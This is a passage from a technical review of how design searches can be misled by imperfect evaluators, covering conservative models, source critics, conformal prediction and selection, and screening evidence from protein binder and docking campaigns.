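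The brute-force search scored 6,000 random combinations of standard alterations on each of three image collections. Two language models, Qwen2.5-Coder and OlympicCoder, each wrote ten programs per collection without fine-tuning. Versions fine-tuned on brute-force results each wrote 270. The researchers then retrained classifiers for 20 epochs with the ten highest-scored programs from each source. The table compares brute force with the language model with the best final result.

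| Image collection | Source | Programs scored | Best accuracy, 1 epoch | Best accuracy, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Brute force | 6,000 | 61.2% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned Qwen | 270 | 59.7% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Brute force | 6,000 | 26.0% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Qwen | 10 | 16.5% | 58.3% |
| SVHN | Brute force | 6,000 | 88.7% | 93.9% |
| SVHN | Fine-tuned Qwen | 270 | 90.6% | 95.9% |

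On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, brute force had the highest one-epoch score but lost clearly after full training. On SVHN it lost on both measures, but the margins were small and might change in a repeat, since each result comes from a single training run.

Among the retrained programs, the rank correlation between the one-epoch score and final accuracy was 0.76 on SVHN but close to zero on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the main classifier. It was impossible to tell from the scores alone which collections had a useful evaluator. Accuracy after ten epochs predicted final accuracy much better, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92, though these figures are optimistic because both measurements come from the same training run.

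Shrestha and colleagues argue that picking the best of thousands of noisy scores hurt brute-force search, and that choosing from a pool of ten avoids this. But selecting on a score with no information is no worse than choosing at random, so selection itself does damage only if the score favours bad programs. There are signs that it did. On CIFAR-10, leaving the images unaltered beat TrivialAugment, a standard method that applies one random alteration per image, by 58.3% to 46.7% after one epoch. After 20 epochs, TrivialAugment was ahead by 80.4% to 76.6%. Strong alterations slow early learning, so a one-epoch test penalises them even when they help later.

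The other explanation is that the language models wrote better programs. All ten of OlympicCoder's CIFAR-10 programs went on to full training, with no selection on score, and the best reached 87.3%. Drawing programs at random from the 6,000 and training classifiers with them for 20 epochs could separate the two explanations. Selection would be to blame for brute force's loss if the random programs did about as well as the language models' programs, and the source of the programs would be to blame if they did as badly as the ones brute force chose. Shrestha and colleagues describe this control but did not run it. At their median time of 14.4 minutes per run on CIFAR-10, ten random programs would have taken about 2.4 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 72 for the brute-force search.

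## Making the evaluator cautious about unfamiliar designs

Limiting selection does not correct the evaluator's errors. A team can also change the evaluator so that it gives unfamiliar designs lower scores or wider error bars. This matters most for learned evaluators, which are fitted to past measurements of mostly ordinary designs but then used to score designs that are meant to be extraordinary. Fannjiang and Listgarten point out that a design problem is easy if its answer lies within the training data, so a hard problem requires scoring designs outside that data. The evaluator's uncertainty estimates also become unreliable there.

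Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, measured an evaluator's error on unfamiliar designs in a molecule design task. The target score rewards molecules that prefer oil to water and are easy to make, and it penalises rings. Only 6.7% of the molecules in the dataset contained a carbon ring. The evaluator's root-mean-square error was 4.6 over the whole dataset, 16.5 on molecules with at least one ring and 25.5 on those with two or more. For comparison, the best molecule in the dataset scored 11.3. These figures imply that the few molecules with rings produced more than four-fifths of the total squared error, and that the error on the rest was only about 1.8. An ordinary search against this evaluator proposed a molecule with two rings, whose target score was poor. Yao and colleagues suspect the cause was the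 shortage of examples with rings.

### Conservative objective models

One remedy is to look for designs that the evaluator probably overrates and train it to score them lower. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do this during training. They take a known design and change it in small steps, each in the direction that raises the evaluator's score fastest (gradient ascent). After 50 steps the design usually has a high score and little resemblance to anything measured. Training then minimises

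½ × mean of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)² over known designs + α × (mean of *f* over found designs − mean of *f* over known designs).

Here *f*(*x*) is the evaluator's score, *y* is the measured value, and the found designs are the end points of the gradient ascent. The first term is ordinary curve fitting. The second lowers scores on the found designs and raises them on the known ones, which stops the evaluator from lowering every score. Because the evaluator changes as it trains, the procedure keeps searching for new designs to use in the second term.

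The weight α sets how cautious the evaluator is. If α is too small, the evaluator still overrates unfamiliar designs. If it is too large, any design that differs from the data scores badly, and the search can't leave its starting point. A large α also distorts scores on known designs. If the model could fit each design separately, the formula would put every known design α above its measured value. The right α depends on the scale of the measurements, so Trabucco and colleagues instead limit how far the average score of the found designs may exceed that of the known ones, and the training procedure adjusts α to stay within that limit.

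"Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization" proves that, with a large enough penalty weight α and some assumptions about smoothness, the average score of the designs the search finds is no higher than their average true value. Individual designs can still be overrated. The final search uses 50 steps of gradient ascent, as training did, to stay in the region where training lowered the scores. The proof doesn't cover designs that gradient ascent never reached, which an evolutionary search or a language model could propose.

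In 2021, conservative models averaged a normalised score of 0.985 on seven tasks, including proteins, superconductors and robot bodies, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent on an ordinary evaluator. But each score was the best true value among 128 designs, so a method could score well even if the other 127 failed.

### Source critics

A source critic leaves the evaluator unchanged and penalises designs that look unlike the known ones. The critic is a small neural network trained to give high scores to known designs and low scores to the search's recent proposals. Its training uses no data on how well designs perform. Yao and colleagues require each new proposal to score at least as high as the average known design. This is a strict standard, because many known designs score below that average.

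In practice they turn this requirement into a penalty. The search maximises

*f*(*x*) − λ × (critic's average score on known designs − critic's score on *x*).

When λ is zero, this is an ordinary search, and when λ is very large, the evaluator has no effect and the search just reproduces designs like those in the data. Yao and colleagues recalculate λ as the search proceeds by trying 200 settings and keeping the one that best solves an approximate version of the constrained problem. No fixed value they tried worked best on all eight of their tasks.

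On the molecule task, the search with a critic proposed a long chain with no rings, whose true score of 22.1 was about twice the best in the dataset. But the critic doesn't distinguish promising unfamiliar designs from dangerous ones, so it would penalise an excellent molecule with rings as heavily as a bad one.

Yao and colleagues compared 16 methods on their eight tasks, first with one check per method and then with 128. The table shows average ranks, where lower is better. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose what to score next.

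| Method | Average rank, 1 check | Average rank, 128 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation with source critic | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Plain Bayesian optimisation | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Gradient ascent with source critic | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Conservative objective model | 5.5 | 8.5 |

Conservative models came second of 16 methods when only one design could be checked, but with 128 checks they fell behind plain Bayesian optimisation. Results on the molecule task suggest why. Plain Bayesian optimisation's single pick had an average true score of −52.5, but the best of its 128 picks averaged 135.3, higher than the 122.1 it reached with the critic. A less cautious search proposes many bad designs and a few excellent ones, and a team with enough checks can find the excellent ones, so caution helps most when a team can check very few designs.

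Conservative training can also fail badly. On a standard test function with only two variables, the conservative model's single pick scored −3,099 on average, compared with −13 for the best known design.

### Autofocusing

Fannjiang and Listgarten proposed retraining the evaluator as the search moves, without new measurements, and called this autofocusing. Each measured design gets a weight *w*, which is the probability that the proposer now generates the design divided by the design's probability in the training distribution. Fannjiang and Park later used the same density ratio to choose search settings. After every round of the search, the evaluator trains again on the same data with the new weights. Designs like the current proposals count more, so the evaluator becomes more accurate where the search is and less accurate elsewhere.

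However, a few designs can end up with nearly all the weight. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², falls as the weight becomes more concentrated. Suppose a team has measured 1,000 designs, of which ten have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5. The effective sample size is then about 39, and an evaluator trained on so little data may be very erratic. Fannjiang and Listgarten reduce the problem by raising each weight to a power, 0.2 in their main experiment. In this example, that raises the effective sample size to about 979, but the largest weights are then only 2.5 times the smallest, so training loses most of its focus on the heavily weighted designs.

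They tested autofocusing on the search for superconductors with a high critical temperature, below which a material conducts without resistance. The training data came from the 80% of materials with the lowest critical temperatures in a collection of 21,263, and a model trained on the whole collection provided the values treated as true. Autofocusing helped all six search methods they tried. With CbAS, a method that already tries to stay near the training data, the median true critical temperature of the top designs rose from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvin. The share of top designs that beat the best training example rose from 0.11% to only 3.78%.

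With another search method, autofocusing raised the evaluator's typical error on the designs it scored from 7.4 to 12.7 kelvin, yet the designs improved from a median of 43.4 kelvin to 71.4. The search had probably moved to a region where better designs were available but harder to score accurately.

Autofocusing didn't show this advantage in the comparison that Trabucco and colleagues published a year later. Across seven tasks, CbAS averaged 0.687 with autofocusing and 0.699 without. On the superconductor task it did worse with autofocusing, at 0.421 against 0.503, although results varied a good deal between runs.

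### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of evaluators trained separately on the same task, often with different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere, so the team can treat a wide spread as a warning. A common rule scores each design by the average prediction minus a multiple of the spread. Suppose five models' predictions average 80 for one enzyme variant, with a standard deviation of 2, and 85 for another, with a standard deviation of 10. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 78 and 75, so the first variant now ranks higher. A stricter rule uses the lowest of the five predictions.

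The stricter rule, using the lowest prediction, did no better than using the mean in tests by Trabucco and colleagues. Gradient ascent averaged 0.829 with the lowest prediction, 0.852 with the mean and 0.750 with a single model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging out the models' separate errors, not from penalising disagreement. Kim and colleagues warn that uncertainty estimates from ensembles of neural networks can be unreliable in practice.

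### What later work says about these methods

Trabucco et al. and Yao et al. each ranked their own method first, on different sets of tasks. These rankings are now mainly of historical interest, and later work gives reasons to doubt that any method is best in general. A 2025 review by Kim et al. treats the methods as parts that a team can combine. A conservative penalty changes what the evaluator learns, autofocusing changes which data it learns from, and a critic restrains the search.

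Their review also reports that evaluators trained to rank designs correctly have been more robust than evaluators trained to minimise squared error. This fits the earlier finding that an evaluator can have a tiny average error and still choose the worst design. The review describes a 2025 benchmark by Qian and colleagues that scores the designs a search passes through as well as its final one. This matters because a team with no further measurements has to guess when to stop, so a method that works well only when stopped at the ideal point is of little use.

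A more serious reason for doubt, from Ma and Zhao's 2026 preprint, is that the same method of training a cautious evaluator can succeed once and fail the next time. They trained evaluators to predict a value low enough that each design's true value should exceed it 80% of the time. On one task, they trained two evaluators with identical settings. On random designs, the two overrated designs by more than the permitted amount at similar rates, 9.0% and 11.6%. When each evaluator picked the top design from pools of 100, the first was safe, but the second overrated its pick by more than the permitted amount 30% of the time.

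They also looked for warning signs that need no checks, using 120 evaluators, 27 of which failed badly in wide searches. For linear models, distance from the training data was an excellent sign. In 97% of random pairs of one failing and one safe model, the failing model's top-ranked designs were further from the data. For models built from decision trees, the figure was 35%, and its difference from 50% could have been chance. The tree models seem to have failed by overrating designs close to the data, where a penalty on unfamiliarity would do little. This result is tentative because only seven tree models failed, all on one task.

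### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out checks to put a margin of error around any evaluator's scores. Suppose a team checks 120 random designs that the evaluator didn't train on and wants a floor that the true value exceeds at least 80% of the time. For each design, the team calculates the evaluator's score minus the true value, then sorts the results from smallest to largest. The margin is the 97th result, because 0.8 × (120 + 1) rounds up to 97. Subtracting this margin from any new design's score gives the floor.

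This argument works however the errors are distributed. If the new design comes from the same source as the 120, its over-prediction is equally likely to fall at any of the 121 positions in the combined list. So the chance that it is no larger than the 97th value is at least 97/121, or just over 80%.

This guarantee holds only on average over all new designs. *Beyond Heuristics*, which applies the method to predictions about chemicals, explains that the intervals can be too wide for drug-like molecules and too narrow for environmental contaminants even when the overall rate looks correct. New chemicals also often differ systematically from the training data. If only the mix of designs differs, and not how structure determines properties, a team can correct for this by weighting the held-out designs by their density ratios, as *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal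 prediction* describes.

In design search, the new designs also depend on the old measurements, because the evaluator learned from those measurements and then influenced which designs the proposer made. Ordinary reweighting doesn't allow for this dependence. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) extends the guarantee to this case, for any kind of regression model. For each possible value of the new design, the method adds the design with that value to the data, then works out how the search would have behaved if each data point in turn had been left out. It computes the weights from these hypothetical searches. The trial value goes into the interval if the new design's error would not be unusually large under those weights.

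The team must be able to calculate how likely its search is to produce any given design. This is possible for a search that samples from known probabilities, but much harder for a long evolutionary run. Aggressive searches also get wide intervals, because few measured designs resemble their proposals. If a search always returns its highest-scored design, usually no measured design carries any weight, and the interval then includes every possible value. A cap on selection bounds the weights, which makes narrower intervals possible.

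### A floor that failed for the winner

Ma and Zhao tested what happens when a team accounts for none of this and applies an ordinary conformal floor to the winner. They used 16 combinations of task, evaluator and training data, with 120 checks each, and set the floor to fail at most 20% of the time. On new random candidates, it failed between 12% and 23% of the time, about as designed. On the winner of a pool of 100, it failed between 0% and 99% of the time, averaging 35% on one task and 48% on the other. The worst case was a linear model that was trained only on below-average neural networks and then used to pick the best one.

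This can easily happen, as in the worked example with normally distributed values and errors. The margin there is 0.84, because one random design in five has an error above that. The highest-scored of 100 designs has an error of 1.8 on average, and its error exceeds the margin nearly nine times in ten.

The floor held for the winner in six of the 16 combinations, but the team could not have identified those six from the 120 random checks. Auditing winners with the same number of checks gave a floor that failed at most 15% of the time in any combination.

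### When evaluators agree and are all wrong

Cautious methods often treat agreement between evaluators as evidence that a score is right. It is good evidence only if the evaluators make different mistakes. Suppose ten models predict the temperature at which an enzyme falls apart. Each has a typical error of 10 °C, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then

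10² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/10).

With independent errors (ρ = 0), the average is typically off by about 3 °C. With ρ = 0.9, it is off by about 9.5 °C, so the nine extra models barely reduce the error. The spread between their predictions also understates the error. It reflects only the part of the error the models don't share, so it is about 3 °C, a third of the actual error. Models trained on the same data are likely to share errors on designs unlike those in the data, which are the designs where a warning is needed.

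Language models share many errors even when different companies made them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differed. Iyengar found a similar overlap among AI judges. A team that switches to a panel of better judges may therefore get fewer errors in total, but disagreement among the judges may give less warning of the errors that remain.

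### Two predictions in place of a test

In one narrow case, drug regulators accept agreement between computer predictions in place of a lab test. Making a drug leaves traces of other chemicals in it, and some of these impurities might damage DNA. The standard check is the Ames test, which tests for mutations in bacteria. Under ICH M7, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, a company can instead use two predictions, one from a program that applies rules written by experts, such as a list of chemical groups known to react with DNA, and one from a statistical model trained on past test results. If neither prediction raises a concern, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without testing it.

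The guideline calls for both a rule-based program and a statistical one because they tend to make different errors. Experts can write rules from knowledge of a chemical reaction even when there are few test results, and a statistical model can pick up patterns that nobody has written down. Their errors are not fully independent, since both programs are often based on the same published tests.

Under ICH M7, the programs should also follow international validation principles, which require each model to have a defined range of chemicals it is meant to cover. If an impurity lies outside that range, the lack of a warning doesn't count as a negative result, and the case needs further assessment. The guideline doesn't apply to some classes of product, including proteins and peptides. It lets a specialist review a positive, negative, conflicting or inconclusive prediction and give reasons for accepting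 or overturning it. For example, the specialist may overturn a warning about a chemical group if the drug contains the same group in the same surroundings and has passed the Ames test. If a warning stands, the company can run the Ames test on the impurity or control it as a mutagen.

A design team can copy the requirements for different kinds of evaluator, a stated range of use and a person who can overrule the result, but it can't assume that the predictions will be as reliable as they are for impurities. An impurity is a by-product of manufacturing, not a molecule picked from 10,000 alternatives because two programs rated it safe. A search that rejects every molecule with a warning will keep the mutagens that both programs miss. If the feature that makes the programs miss them also raises the activity score, the search will favour them, so the team would need to run the Ames test on the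 molecule it chooses.

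## Choosing which designs to check

A team with more promising designs than it can check has to use the evaluator's scores to choose a shortlist, however cautious the evaluator is. The number of good designs the checks find depends on how accurately the evaluator screens and how common good designs are in the pool.

### Why most designs that pass can be bad

Suppose the enzyme team's screen passes 80% of good variants and 5% of bad ones. The pool has 100 good variants and 9,900 bad ones, so 80 good and 495 bad variants pass, and about 14% of those that pass are good. If the team checks 100 of them at random, it will find about 14 good variants, compared with about one if it checks 100 from the unscreened pool.

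This screen classifies 95% of all variants correctly, yet 86% of the variants it passes are bad, because bad variants outnumber good ones by 99 to 1. A pass multiplies the odds that a variant is good by 0.80/0.05, or 16, raising them from 1:99 to 16:99.

If good variants are ten times rarer, the same multiplication raises the odds from 1:999 to 16:999. Eight good and about 500 bad variants pass, so only 1.6% of those that pass are good. The screen still improves the yield about sixteenfold, but 100 checks now find an average of about 1.6 good variants, and none about one time in six.

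When good designs are rare, rejecting more bad designs helps more than keeping every good one. Suppose a pool has 100 good variants and a screen passes 80 of them, and 14% of all the variants it passes are good. Passing all 100 would raise that share to 17%. Halving the number of bad variants that pass would instead raise it to 24%.

### Adding another screen

The team could add a second screen with the same two rates. If its errors are independent of the first screen's, it passes 64 of the 80 good variants and about 25 of the 495 bad ones, so 72% of the variants that pass both are good. If it makes exactly the same errors, all 575 variants pass again and the share of good ones stays at 14%.

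| Good variants in 10,000 | Screening | Good that pass | Bad that pass | Share good | Good found with 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | One screen | 80 | 495 | 14% | 14 |
| 100 | Two, same errors | 80 | 495 | 14% | 14 |
| 100 | Two, independent errors | 64 | 25 | 72% | 64 |
| 10 | None | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 10 | One screen | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 1.6 |
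| 10 | Two, independent errors | 6.4 | 25 | 20% | 6.4 |

Most real pairs of screens fall between these extremes. Suppose the added screen passes 5% of bad variants in general but 30% of the bad variants that fooled the original. The good share is then 30%. An added screen can even lower the good share. If it passes all 495 bad variants that fooled the original but drops a fifth of the good ones, the share falls to 11%. A team should therefore judge a new screen on designs that passed the old one, because its accuracy on random designs doesn't show whether the two screens make the same errors.

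Every screen also loses some good designs, so at some point it is better to stop screening. After two independent screens, 89 variants remain, few enough for the team to check them all. A third independent screen would raise the share of good variants to 98%, but it would reduce their number from 64 to 51.

### Conformal selection

The team in this example knows its screen's error rates, but a real team has to learn them from checks. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) describes a method called conformal selection, which uses past checks to produce a shortlist directly. The method limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of bad designs on the list. It builds on the same theory as the conformal margins of error described earlier.

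The team needs *calibration designs*, which it has already checked and which the evaluator did not train on. For a property that a design either has or lacks, and with the scoring rule that Jin and Candès recommend, each new candidate gets a p-value of

(1 + number of bad calibration designs that outscore it) / (*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of calibration designs, good and bad. A small p-value means that bad designs rarely score so high. The team then sorts its *m* candidates by p-value and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *qk*/*m*. Here *q* is the share of bad designs the team will tolerate. The first *k* candidates form the shortlist. This cut-off rule is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of testing many hypotheses at once.

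For example, consider a search with 99 calibration designs, 20 new candidates and a tolerance of 20%. If four bad calibration designs outscore a candidate, its p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. Suppose the six smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09, and all the others exceed 0.2. The limit *qk*/*m* is 0.05 for the fifth candidate, which meets it, and 0.06 for the sixth, which doesn't, so the shortlist has five designs. The calibration data suggest that about 5% of designs from this source are bad and score at least as high as the fifth candidate. About one of the 20 candidates should therefore be such a design, which would make up 20% of the shortlist.

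The limit holds on average over many repetitions, so a particular list can exceed it. It holds for any evaluator, but a poor one produces short or empty lists.

Jin and Candès use a dataset of molecules tested for activity against HIV, only 3% of them active, to show why ordinary conformal prediction isn't enough. They calibrated a deep-learning model so that its prediction sets contained the right answer for 90% of molecules. About 80% of the molecules it then labelled as definitely active were inactive. Only about 30 of every 1,000 molecules in the dataset are active, but a 90% guarantee permits 100 errors, and all of them can be inactive molecules labelled active. Even with a 99% guarantee, more than 35% of the selected molecules were inactive. Conformal selection kept the share of inactive molecules among those it selected very close to the chosen limit.

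Conformal selection needs many calibration checks when good designs are rare, because the smallest possible p-value with *n* calibration checks is 1/(*n* + 1). If the enzyme team used all 100 of its checks as calibration and allowed 20% of its list to be bad, about 500 of its 10,000 candidates would have to outscore every bad calibration variant before any could enter the list. Only 100 good variants exist, so the list would almost always be empty, even if the evaluator ranked every good variant above every bad one. With such an evaluator, the team would need around 400 calibration checks. The method is therefore more useful to a team that already has hundreds or thousands of measurements.

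### When the proposer adapts

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which roughly means that swapping calibration designs with new candidates would not change any probabilities. Jin and Candès give drug libraries as a case where this is realistic. If a team checks a random sample of a fixed library and then selects from the rest, the random draw ensures exchangeability.

Calibrating on random designs fails when the proposer learns from the evaluator's scores. Suppose a team calibrates on 99 random designs, none of which uses a certain loophole in the evaluator. An evolutionary search then returns 100 candidates, and 90 of them exploit the loophole for a top score. Each of the 90 gets a p-value of 0.01, and all of them enter a shortlist that is supposed to contain at most 20% bad designs on average. The calibration data correctly show how often random designs earn undeserved high scores,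 but the rate is higher among designs found by the search.

The team can restore the guarantee by freezing the pool once the search ends, checking a random sample from it, and using the results as calibration data for the rest. This leaves fewer checks for the most promising designs. Alternatively, the team can use Fannjiang and Park's 2025 method for choosing search settings, which works with held-out designs that differ from the proposals. However, that method is for approving a setting's output as a whole and doesn't identify which designs to check.

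Another extension, *Confidence on the Focal* (2024), constructs prediction sets that remain valid for designs after a team has selected them, including those on a conformal shortlist. It relies on the same calibration data, so a proposer that adapts to the scores causes the same problem.

### Evidence from protein binders

Researchers have an unusual amount of laboratory evidence on screening *de novo* binders, which are small proteins designed from scratch to attach to a chosen target protein. The evaluator is usually a structure-prediction model such as AlphaFold, which predicts how the two proteins fit together and gives a confidence score. The check is a measurement of binding.

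*Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* puts success rates in the early campaigns below 1%, or below 0.01% for some targets. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, researchers generated about 2 million designs per target and tested about 20,000 of them. They chose roughly 15,000 of these with physics-based filters and the other 5,000 by adding an AlphaFold 2 confidence threshold. Baker Lab's *deep learning improves protein binder design tenfold* (2023) reports a tenfold increase in success from this kind of screening, but success rates stayed below 1%, and some targets yielded no binder. As in the enzyme example, most designs still failed despite the large relative improvement, because the base rate was so low.

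Computed scores are hard to compare between studies because evaluation protocols are not standardised (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *ProtDBench*). Overath and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, avoided this problem by running the same set of prediction programs on 3,766 tested designs for 15 targets. They compared more than 200 features by average precision, which is calculated by going down a ranked list, noting the share of binders so far at each new binder, and averaging those shares. A random order gives roughly the overall hit rate.

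The best single score was ipSAE, a measure of AlphaFold 3's confidence in the contact between the two proteins. Its average precision was 1.4 times that of ipAE, a commonly used score, though performance varied by target. Adding physical descriptions of the contact surface, such as how closely the two shapes match, improved the predictions, which suggests that the errors from the physical descriptions partly differ from those of ipSAE.

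*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) tested newer predictors on 3,532 designs from the same dataset, of which 391 (11%) had bound. Average precision was 0.55 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.66 for a combination of three newer models, though the interval for the gain ran from 0.02 to 0.26. Adding a measure of whether the predicted structure matched the intended one made no difference. This measure had only a quarter of the weight, and it was unlikely to catch the three models' errors because it came from their own predictions.

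Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, then had its models run whole design campaigns with the combined score as the main guide. Two independent laboratories measured 1,320 designs for 15 targets, and 354 of them (27%) bound. In the 41 ranked lists from the main campaigns, hit rates fell steadily further down the list:

| Designs counted from each list | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Top-ranked design only | 49% |
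| Top 5 | 44% |
| Top 10 | 39% |
| All 30 | 28% |

Being ranked first improved the odds of binding by a factor of about 2.5, far less than the factor of 16 in the enzyme example. One reason is that Claude had already used the same score to choose the 30 designs, so all the scores on each list were fairly high. Shanehsazzadeh rescored the designs with the original three predictors and got an average precision of 0.52, where chance would give 0.31. Seven other predictors, not used in the ranking score, reached 0.57 on the same designs. The difference is small, but it would be expected if a screen with different errors can still provide useful information after the original screen has been applied.

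The scores did not predict which targets would fail. Designs for the three least successful targets, which produced 4 binders from 210 designs, had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, close to the medians of 0.72 for two of the successful targets. Higher scores were also only weakly correlated with tighter binding (rank correlation 0.16), so the evaluator was more useful for finding designs that meet a threshold than for identifying the best one. The checks were imperfect too, since the two laboratories' raw results agreed on 89% of the designs they both measured.

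The source of the designs can matter more than how they are screened. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* describes a competition to design binders for CD20, a protein on the surface of certain immune cells. The organisers tested the designs in engineered immune cells, and 707 of the 12,000 worked. Team hit rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%, a 64-fold difference that also reflects each team's own screening. A filter the researchers devised after seeing the results nearly doubled the success rate, but such filters usually do worse on new designs.

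*Beyond Structure and Affinity* re-analysed that competition and another with 603 designs, using models trained on natural proteins to predict properties such as disorder and a tendency to clump. Some of these predicted properties were associated with success in ways that structural scoring had missed. But several of the associations depended on context, so a team can't assume that a filter from one campaign will work in the next.

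### Evidence from docking

Drug researchers now dock billions of "make-on-demand" molecules, which a supplier can synthesise but nobody has yet made, and then test a few dozen or a few hundred of them. Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, has studied how the top-ranked molecules change as these libraries grow.

Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, found that docking scores kept improving as the library grew, but that the best scores increasingly belonged to artefacts, molecules that score well because of gaps in the scoring function. When the group docked 1.3 billion molecules against the σ2 receptor, the software had placed hydrogen atoms in the wrong positions (the wrong tautomer) in more than 98 of the top 100. These artefacts were almost absent beyond the top 100,000.

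They explain this by supposing that one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact with a top score. A library of a million molecules would then have ten artefacts, which take up a tenth of the top 100. A library of a billion would have 10,000, enough to fill the top 100. Such artefacts are so rare that control tests before a campaign usually miss them, and fixing one kind may not help with the next target. For the dopamine D4 receptor, the main artefacts were molecules bent into strained shapes.

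Rescoring the top-ranked designs by another method is one defence against the evaluator's errors. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) rescored top-ranked molecules with different physical models, such as calculations of binding energy. This moved high-ranking non-binders down the list for nine targets and left true binders relatively unaffected. The tests used molecules whose activity the researchers already knew.

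Finding the molecules with the best docking scores faster does not protect against artefacts. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes a method that prioritises molecules within a huge library so that researchers don't have to dock them all. In retrospective trials, it recovered up to 92% of the "virtual hits", the molecules that full docking would have rated highly. This greatly reduces the computing needed, but an artefact that scores well in docking also counts as a virtual hit.

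Small tests have made it hard to tell how well docking works. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared two screens against the enzyme β-lactamase. The older screen docked 99 million molecules and tested 44. The newer one docked 1.7 billion and tested 1,521. The hit rate doubled, and the newer screen found 50 times as many inhibitors, mostly because it tested 35 times as many molecules. When the researchers drew smaller samples from the 1,521, the hit rate became stable only once the samples included several hundred molecules.

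If the true hit rate is 10%, testing 44 molecules will usually produce between one and eight hits, a measured rate of 2% to 18%. With 400 molecules, the range is about 7% to 13%. The doubled hit rate is therefore uncertain, because the older figure comes from only 44 tests. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, which compares libraries of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules, also found higher hit rates at better scores and more potent molecules in the larger library. However, the researchers acknowledge that their smaller campaign, which tested 34 molecules, was underpowered.

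### Spreading the checks

Near-copies of the winner share its errors, so checking several of them is a poor use of scarce checks. Suppose each family of similar designs has a 14% chance of being good, and its members all succeed or fail together. Ten checks on one family have a 14% chance of finding a good design, while one check on each of ten families has a 78% chance. The expected number of good designs is 1.4 either way, but checking only one family usually finds none and occasionally finds ten versions of the same thing. Near-copies become worth checking once a member of the family has worked and the team wants to improve on it.

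Picking the top-ranked designs seldom gives a diverse set. Lyu and colleagues found that the share of close relatives among the 5,000 best-scoring molecules rose as the library grew. The instructions in the Anthropic campaigns required each target's 30 designs to come from at least three generation methods, with no method supplying more than half. This diversity can't help if the target itself causes the failures. If each top-five design had bound independently with a probability of 44%, about 94% of the lists would have had at least one binder in their top five. Only 27 of 41 (about 66%) did, because failures were concentrated on particular targets.

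Checking designs with a range of scores also helps. Lyu and colleagues recommend taking some molecules from further down the ranking, not only from the top. In their simulations of large libraries, picking 20 molecules from each of five bands, from ranks 1–100 to ranks 100,001–1,000,000, reduced the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. This sacrifices few hits if molecules with slightly lower scores are nearly as good. On two receptors where the group had tested about 500 molecules from across the score range, the hit rate rose with the score and then levelled off, and a billion-molecule library can have hundreds of thousands of molecules on that plateau. Against β-lactamase, however, hit rates improved steadily with score, so going further down the list would sacrifice more hits.

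Checking designs that scored below the threshold is the only direct way to find out how many good ones a screen rejects. The enzyme team's screen discards 20 good variants along with 9,405 bad ones. If the team checks only variants that passed, it will learn that 14% of those are good, but not whether the screen keeps 80% of all the good variants or 8%. Past results from a screened list can also make an evaluator look useless, because they show only how well it separates designs that all scored well.

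A few such checks can reveal only a large fault in the screen. Ten random checks among the enzyme team's rejects would find a good variant about 2% of the time. But if the screen were discarding a class of good designs that made up a tenth of the rejects, ten checks would find at least one 65% of the time. Checks just below the threshold are more likely to find good designs, but they won't reveal a class of good designs that the evaluator scores very low.

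A team with plenty of calibration data can also use conformal selection to choose which designs to discard. Jin and Candès note that swapping the roles of good and bad outcomes limits the expected share of good designs among those discarded. The calibration data must then include low-scoring designs, so a team that has checked only its favourites can't use the method this way.

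## Keeping predictions and reused checks out of the final verdict

After the real checks, a team has measurements for a few designs and only predictions for the rest. It still has to decide which design to accept, what performance to report and when to stop searching. The team can inadvertently base any of these decisions on predictions, for example by stopping the search because the evaluator's confidence score is high, or by reporting a predicted activity as a measured one.

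Ma and Zhao propose a strict rule in their August preprint. The team may use predictions in any way to decide what to try next, and may even train the evaluator on them. But only real checks may count when the team accepts a design, rules one out, reports a value or ends the search. Under this rule, a team can leave a low-scoring design unchecked, but it can't then claim that the design is worse than the one it chose.

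### Why the rule works for any evaluator

Suppose a team wants to identify the best design in a fixed pool. Each design gets an interval with a lower limit L and an upper limit U, calculated from its own checks. After *k* checks, the interval is the average measurement plus or minus

σ√((2/*k*) ln(π²N*k*²/3δ)),

where σ is the scale of the measurement noise, N is the number of designs and δ is the permitted chance of a wrong verdict. The interval of an unchecked design covers every possible value. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true values throughout the campaign.

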